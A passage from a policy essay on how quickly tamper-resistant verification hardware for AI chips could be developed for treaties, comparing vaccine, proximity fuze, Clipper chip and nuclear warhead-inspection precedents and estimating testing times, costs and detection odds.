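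The most useful risk to take is processing wafers before the attackers finish testing the feature. Ten thousand wafers could hold 600,000 chips the size of Nvidia's H100, or 300,000 working ones if half had defects. At about $30,000 each, the finished working chips would be worth $9 billion. The program should therefore hold the processed wafers until the attackers finish, and only then add expensive memory and packaging. If the attackers fail to break the feature, up to 120 days of factory work will already be done.

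The financial loss might be smaller still. Unlike an unsuccessful vaccine, which is worthless, a chip with a broken license check can still run AI models, so customers short of computing power would buy it. But selling the chips would be bad for a treaty. If they were as powerful as H100s, 300,000 of them could do ten of the example training runs at once, with no reliable feature to reveal it. The program should decide in advance whether it will destroy the wafers, and budget accordingly.

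Making ten thousand wafers would take up about 6% of TSMC's monthly 3-nanometer capacity, and other customers would have to wait. If the attackers find a flaw that only new transistors can fix, the program would have to request that capacity again.

### Promising a market

Guaranteed purchases help when a company fears that nobody will buy its product. Pfizer's contract worked much like what economists call an advance market commitment, a binding promise to provide a market for something that doesn't exist yet.

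CNAS borrowed from vaccine policy when it proposed "advance export market commitments", which would reward security features with access to export markets. For example, the US government could agree not to extend export controls to more countries, or make it easier to sell to lower-risk customers in China.

Export access would be a better incentive for AI chipmakers than a purchase guarantee. Nvidia can already sell every chip it makes, so a promise to buy more would give it little reason to add a feature its customers don't want. Only the government can grant an export license. But a later president could change the export rules after the company had spent years on the feature, whereas Pfizer had a contract with a fixed price. A promise of export access would be more convincing if Congress wrote it into law.

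The reward also has to depend on how well the chip resists attack, because a company could install every feature on a list and still sell a chip that a skilled attacker can defeat. CNAS separately proposes hiring people to attack chips and rewarding those who find flaws, starting with a public prize for breaking the security on existing chips. The government could make such attacks a condition of the reward by granting market access only after a design has been through them.

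Purchase guarantees make more sense for add-on devices, which have few commercial buyers. A startup building them would probably also need milestone payments like Moderna's, since it couldn't wait years for its first income. Contracts for these devices could also copy a term from five of the six Warp Speed contracts: if a company gave up production or went bankrupt, it would have to license its technology so that another manufacturer could supply the government.

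### When is the testing finished?

Moderna's researchers knew before their trial started that 151 COVID-19 cases would be enough for the final analysis. No set number of failed attacks is enough to show that a chip is secure. Even if a hundred attacks fail, nobody can calculate the chance that the next one will succeed, partly because the next attacker can learn from the first hundred.

A trial can put an upper limit on how common a harm is even if it finds no cases. If none of 15,000 vaccinated people has a certain reaction, statisticians can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 1 person in 5,000. A trial can still miss rarer reactions. In April 2021, about six weeks after FDA authorized the Janssen vaccine, US officials recommended pausing its use because of six reported cases of a rare and severe type of blood clot. Unlike a clot, which doesn't spread from one patient to others,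 an attack that works on one chip may work on every chip of the same design.

A treaty could follow the model of the emergency authorization, which is temporary and which FDA can revoke. The parties would accept a device provisionally after, say, 90 days of attacks, let the attacks continue, and withdraw their acceptance if someone broke it. They would have to choose the 90 days based on how much risk they were willing to take, since no result would show that the device was safe. Withdrawal would be harder than it was for Janssen's vaccine, which clinics could stop giving the same day, because a broken device might already be in use on a million chips.

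## Why do these precedents overstate the speed for tamper-resistant hardware?

The proximity fuze, the processor patches and the COVID-19 vaccines reached use in 7 to 29 months, and the people who received them wanted them to work. The owner of an AI chip may want its verification feature to fail, so a skeptic can argue that tamper-resistant hardware would take much longer than these precedents suggest. Most of the claims in this argument depend on how hard the owner will try to defeat the feature.

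### An opponent who studies the device

Wartime engineers also faced opponents who adapted, but the Allies hid the fuze from the enemy for almost two years. The Clipper chip is a closer precedent, because the government intended it for use by people who might want to defeat it.

In 1992, AT&T announced a telephone device that would protect calls from eavesdroppers, including the police. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly drew up an alternative, the Clipper encryption chip, which the government announced in April 1993. Clipper would encrypt calls strongly but also send an encrypted copy of each call's key, which investigators with legal authority could decrypt.

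Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, got samples of a related device from the NSA, with permission to publish what he found. Much of the design was secret, and he worked only through the device's ordinary interface. By April 1994 he had written a paper showing that users could keep the strong encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless.

According to the privacy group EPIC, outside experts had supported the proposal in July 1993 and the White House adopted the chip in February 1994. The experts had reviewed the cipher, but the flaw was in the safeguard around it. Reviewers of an AI chip could make the same mistake if they tested the encryption thoroughly but not the rule that decides when the chip may run.

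Clipper was defunct by 1996, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*, though probably not mainly because of the flaw. Blaze thinks the plan would have failed anyway, partly because encryption in software was becoming almost free. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed people involved in the policy and concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign customers was decisive.

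Clipper is good evidence that a motivated outsider can find a serious flaw in a hurried design within a year. It provides little evidence about tamper-resistant packaging, which Blaze didn't need to attack.

### A rival who has to trust it

Critics also asked why anyone should trust a cipher that the NSA had designed in secret. The agency didn't publish it until 1998, after the government had given up on Clipper. Chinese officials would ask the same question about an American verification feature, and would probably want to see much more than its cipher.

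Nuclear weapons specialists have worked on this problem for decades. An inspector can confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal design secrets. Specialists therefore put the detector behind an information barrier, a system that analyzes the measurement and shows only a pass or fail. The host must be sure that the system leaks nothing else, and the inspector must be sure that the host hasn't rigged the result. Ordinary tests can't rule out rigging, because a hidden switch could make the instrument behave correctly until the real inspection.

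A device that checks AI work has to satisfy its owner and the inspector in the same way.

| Effort | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1997 | Instrument demonstrated in June 2009 | 11.5 years |
| Britain and Norway | 2007 | Instrument working in a laboratory in April 2015 | About 8 years |
| The field as a whole | Around 1990 | No widely accepted instrument by 2019 | Almost 30 years |

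The start date in the first row comes from *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*. The project produced an instrument called AVNG, which checked whether a sample contained plutonium, whether the mix of isotopes was right, and whether there was enough of it, and gave a yes or no for each. The United States paid for it, according to *AVNG* (Smith and Macarthur, 2019). Russian engineers built it at Sarov and demonstrated it there to observers from both countries, as *AVNG System Demonstration* describes.

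Britain began its own research in 1998 and later worked with Norway on a simpler instrument. The two governments' paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), reports that the instrument could recognize weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The governments were still working out how to interpret its results for an unknown object in the field.

None of these projects was a crash program, so they are a poor guide to how fast one could go. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, writes that AVNG took "much too long" and blames staff turnover, budgets and policy for some of the delay. In the early stages, the American and Russian experts met in person only twice a year, and direct work on the instrument began several years after 1997. In Britain, no pending treaty depended on the research, which Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, traces partly to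 divisions over nuclear weapons within the Labour Party.

Luke also concludes that adversaries can design an instrument together, though it takes a lot of work. Agreeing on three narrow questions at the start helped. The parties to an AI verification program could do the same by agreeing on one claim, such as the inference-only rule, before their engineers choose any hardware.

The lack of an accepted instrument after almost 30 years is harder to dismiss. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, attribute it to a lack of trust in the electronics. They built a prototype around an Apple IIe home computer, whose processor design dates from the 1970s. The processor's designers could not have known it would be used to inspect warheads, so a deliberate backdoor is very unlikely. The prototype distinguished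 between similar radiation sources in two to three minutes.

The Apple's processor has about 4,200 transistors, and an Nvidia H100 has about 19 million times as many. Two governments might be able to examine a small checking device closely enough to trust it, but they are much less likely to manage that with a whole AI chip, even if a crash program gives them unlimited money.

They would also have to trust the factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes sabotage by states during design or manufacture as a more serious threat than their attacks on individual chips, because one change can affect a whole production run. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique protects well enough against such sabotage and recommends combining several.

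### An owner with years of access

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that commercial chip security relies on people with physical access not to attack the device. An AI chip's owner has that access for years and can practice on spare chips before attacking a monitored one.

The best reply is Ansari's point that a chip only has to leave evidence of an attack by a state. For companies and other private groups, it only has to make cheating cost more than compliance. Tamper evidence is also more effective than it sounds, because a forbidden training run is so large.

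Suppose the owner of the 30,000-chip cluster in the running example tampers with the monitor on every chip. Inspectors examine ten at random, and they are only good enough to notice tampering half the time. Their chance of noticing it at least once is

1 − 0.5^10 ≈ 99.9%.

The owner could instead tamper with 300 chips, or 1% of the cluster. Inspectors would then have to examine about 300 chips for a 78% chance of finding one that had been tampered with. But those 300 chips would need about 26 years to finish a training run that takes the full cluster 96 days.

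At one hour per chip, tampering with the whole cluster would also take 15 technicians a year, and any of them might reveal it. The owner would have to hide both the work and its traces from every inspection during that time.

This reply is strong for physical attacks on one chip at a time, but it fails if the owner finds a flaw like Clipper's. Such a flaw can be exploited on every device without opening any of them, so inspectors would find no damage. A crash program should give the logic and firmware at least as much attention as the enclosure. It should also give each device its own key, so that a key stolen from one can't be used to forge another's records.

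Inspectors also have to know what an untouched device looks like. Norway and Britain learned this in a 2010 exercise, in which Norwegian inspectors visited a British nuclear weapons site. For security reasons, their hosts wouldn't discuss how the weapon containers were built, so the inspectors couldn't judge how well their seals would work on them. For AI chips, the two sides should agree on the design of the enclosure before installation, and inspectors should keep a few untouched examples for comparison.

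### How long should attackers get?

Hardware attackers need time to learn how a device works, prepare their equipment and repeat an experiment until they trust the result. They usually ruin some samples in the process. More teams can try more ideas at once, but two teams don't learn the design in half the time. If the attackers find a flaw, the engineers have to repair it and the attackers have to examine the whole device again.

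Suppose each round of attacks lasts 90 days and the first one finds a flaw. An add-on device that engineers can repair in a week would take

90 + 7 + 90 = 187 days.

A chip that needs a full respin, with priority at every stage, would take

90 + 114 + 90 = 294 days.

The 90 days are an assumption, and a government in a hurry might choose 60, but skipping the second round would be reckless.

Official certification takes about as long. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme that covers the chips in bank cards and passports, a licensed laboratory studies the design and tries to break samples, and a government body then reviews its work. For a security chip, the process commonly takes six months to two years. FIPS 140, the US and Canadian standard for encryption products, had a backlog in the early 2020s that could add more than a year.

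A crash program could shorten the wait for a certificate by hiring more reviewers and starting the paperwork while the design is still changing. It could also run the laboratory's tests at the same time as its own attacks. The certificate would be useful evidence for a domestic regulator but would mean less to a rival government, because commercial evaluators don't try to match the attacks a state could develop with thousands of samples and years of work.

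A period without a successful attack is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose ten skilled teams attack a device for three months and all fail, which amounts to 2.5 team-years of work. If successful attacks come at random and at a steady rate, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the rate is below

3 ÷ 2.5 = 1.2 per team-year.

At that rate, a single team would break the device in ten months on average. Suppose a state has ten equally good teams attacking the device for five years. To be 95% confident that the state has less than a one-in-ten chance of breaking it, the program would need about 1,400 team-years of failed attacks. Even that would probably be too few, because real attackers improve with practice.

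Three months of testing without a successful attack therefore show only that a device isn't easy to break with methods the testers know. This is well worth knowing, since a single researcher with samples found Clipper's flaw. But no test short enough for a crash program can show that a device will resist a determined state for five years.

### A flaw that nobody can recall

A permanent flaw in an AI chip would be expensive to remove. Replacing the 30,000 chips in the example cluster would cost about $510 million, at $17,000 per H100-equivalent. If the flaw were instead in an add-on device that covered eight chips, the owner would need only 3,750 new devices, which would cost about $19 million even at an assumed $5,000 each. So the claim that designers can't undo their mistakes is strong for circuits inside the AI chip but fairly weak for a device beside it.

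The parties could also keep other checks running while they replace a broken device. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features inside the chip
- network taps
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each layer could be fairly weak if the layers fail independently. Suppose each has only a 30% chance of catching a violation. Together, the six would catch it with probability

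1 − 0.7^6 ≈ 88%.

The last three layers depend on people and need little new technology. On their own they would have a 66% chance, so governments could begin with them while engineers work on the rest. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

The layers are less independent in practice. If only a few loyal people know about a violation, whistleblower programs and interviews may both miss it. A network tap and a power sensor could also share a flawed security processor. A crash program can reduce the risk of shared hardware flaws by having different teams build the devices from different parts, which costs more but doesn't have to take longer.

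### Successes that people remember

People choose the proximity fuze and the COVID-19 vaccines as precedents because they worked. If 20 crash programs each had a one-in-four chance of finishing within three years, about five would succeed. If historians then wrote mostly about those five, readers would think that urgency nearly always works.

Failures are easy to find. In April 1984, the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but forty years later none had been licensed. Germany never produced an equivalent of the proximity fuze, though it was fighting the same war. Even Operation Warp Speed paid for vaccines that never received US authorization.

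This is a sound objection to treating the famous schedules as typical, though they can still show how fast a program may go when nearly everything works. The skeptics' examples are selective too, since Clipper and the warhead instruments are prominent partly because they disappointed. A fair estimate of the odds would need a list of programs compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out.

The successful programs also had a lot of earlier work to build on, as a chip program does for some features. CNAS notes that Apple already uses on-chip security to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, and Google uses it to check that the chips in its data centers haven't been compromised. Ansari rates remote attestation built on such commercial technology as a near-term engineering job. But a version that could resist a state with physical access to the chips still needs research.

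### Which claims hold against which attacker

| Claim | Minimally adversarial | Covertly adversarial | Openly adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent adapts to the device | Weak, since few owners will pay for the research | Strong for flaws that work on every device, weaker for physical attacks | Strong |
| The owner has the device for years | Weak | Moderate, if inspectors can visit | Strong |
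| A rival state must trust the device | Doesn't apply under domestic law | Strong | Strong, and the trust has to exist before relations break down |
| Nobody can recall a flaw | Moderate, since the law can require a replacement | Strong for AI chips, weak for add-on devices | Strong for both, since the owner can refuse a replacement |
| People remember the successes | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| There is less earlier work to use | Weak | Moderate | Strong |

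The precedents are a reasonable guide to how quickly a well-run program could build hardware for a domestic rule. Hardware for a treaty between states that want to keep it would take longer, because it would also need adversarial testing and examination by the rival state. The vaccine and fuze programs had no close equivalent to either stage. The precedents can't be used to estimate a date for hardware that would withstand a state that has decided to break the treaty, because none of them produced a device that could resist tampering by its owner without help from inspectors.

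These differences are a good reason to introduce a feature in stages. CNAS suggests flexible export licenses, under which the places a chip could be exported to would depend on its security features. A chip with modest protection could go first to low-risk customers, and the government would rely on it in riskier settings only after more testing. Engineers would learn from real use, and governments could start using the feature before a tamper-proof version was ready.

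Nuclear inspections developed in much the same way. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed three types of nuclear agreement and found that the strongest verification system for each came after weaker ones. None of the three strongest systems has had a known major failure, although they have faced only a few known attempts at serious violations.

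Some of the weaker systems failed. An earlier system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons focused on sites that countries had declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and governments greatly strengthened the system only afterwards. An early AI verification system could miss a violation in the same way, so the first agreement that relies on one should cover something for which the parties could tolerate a missed violation.
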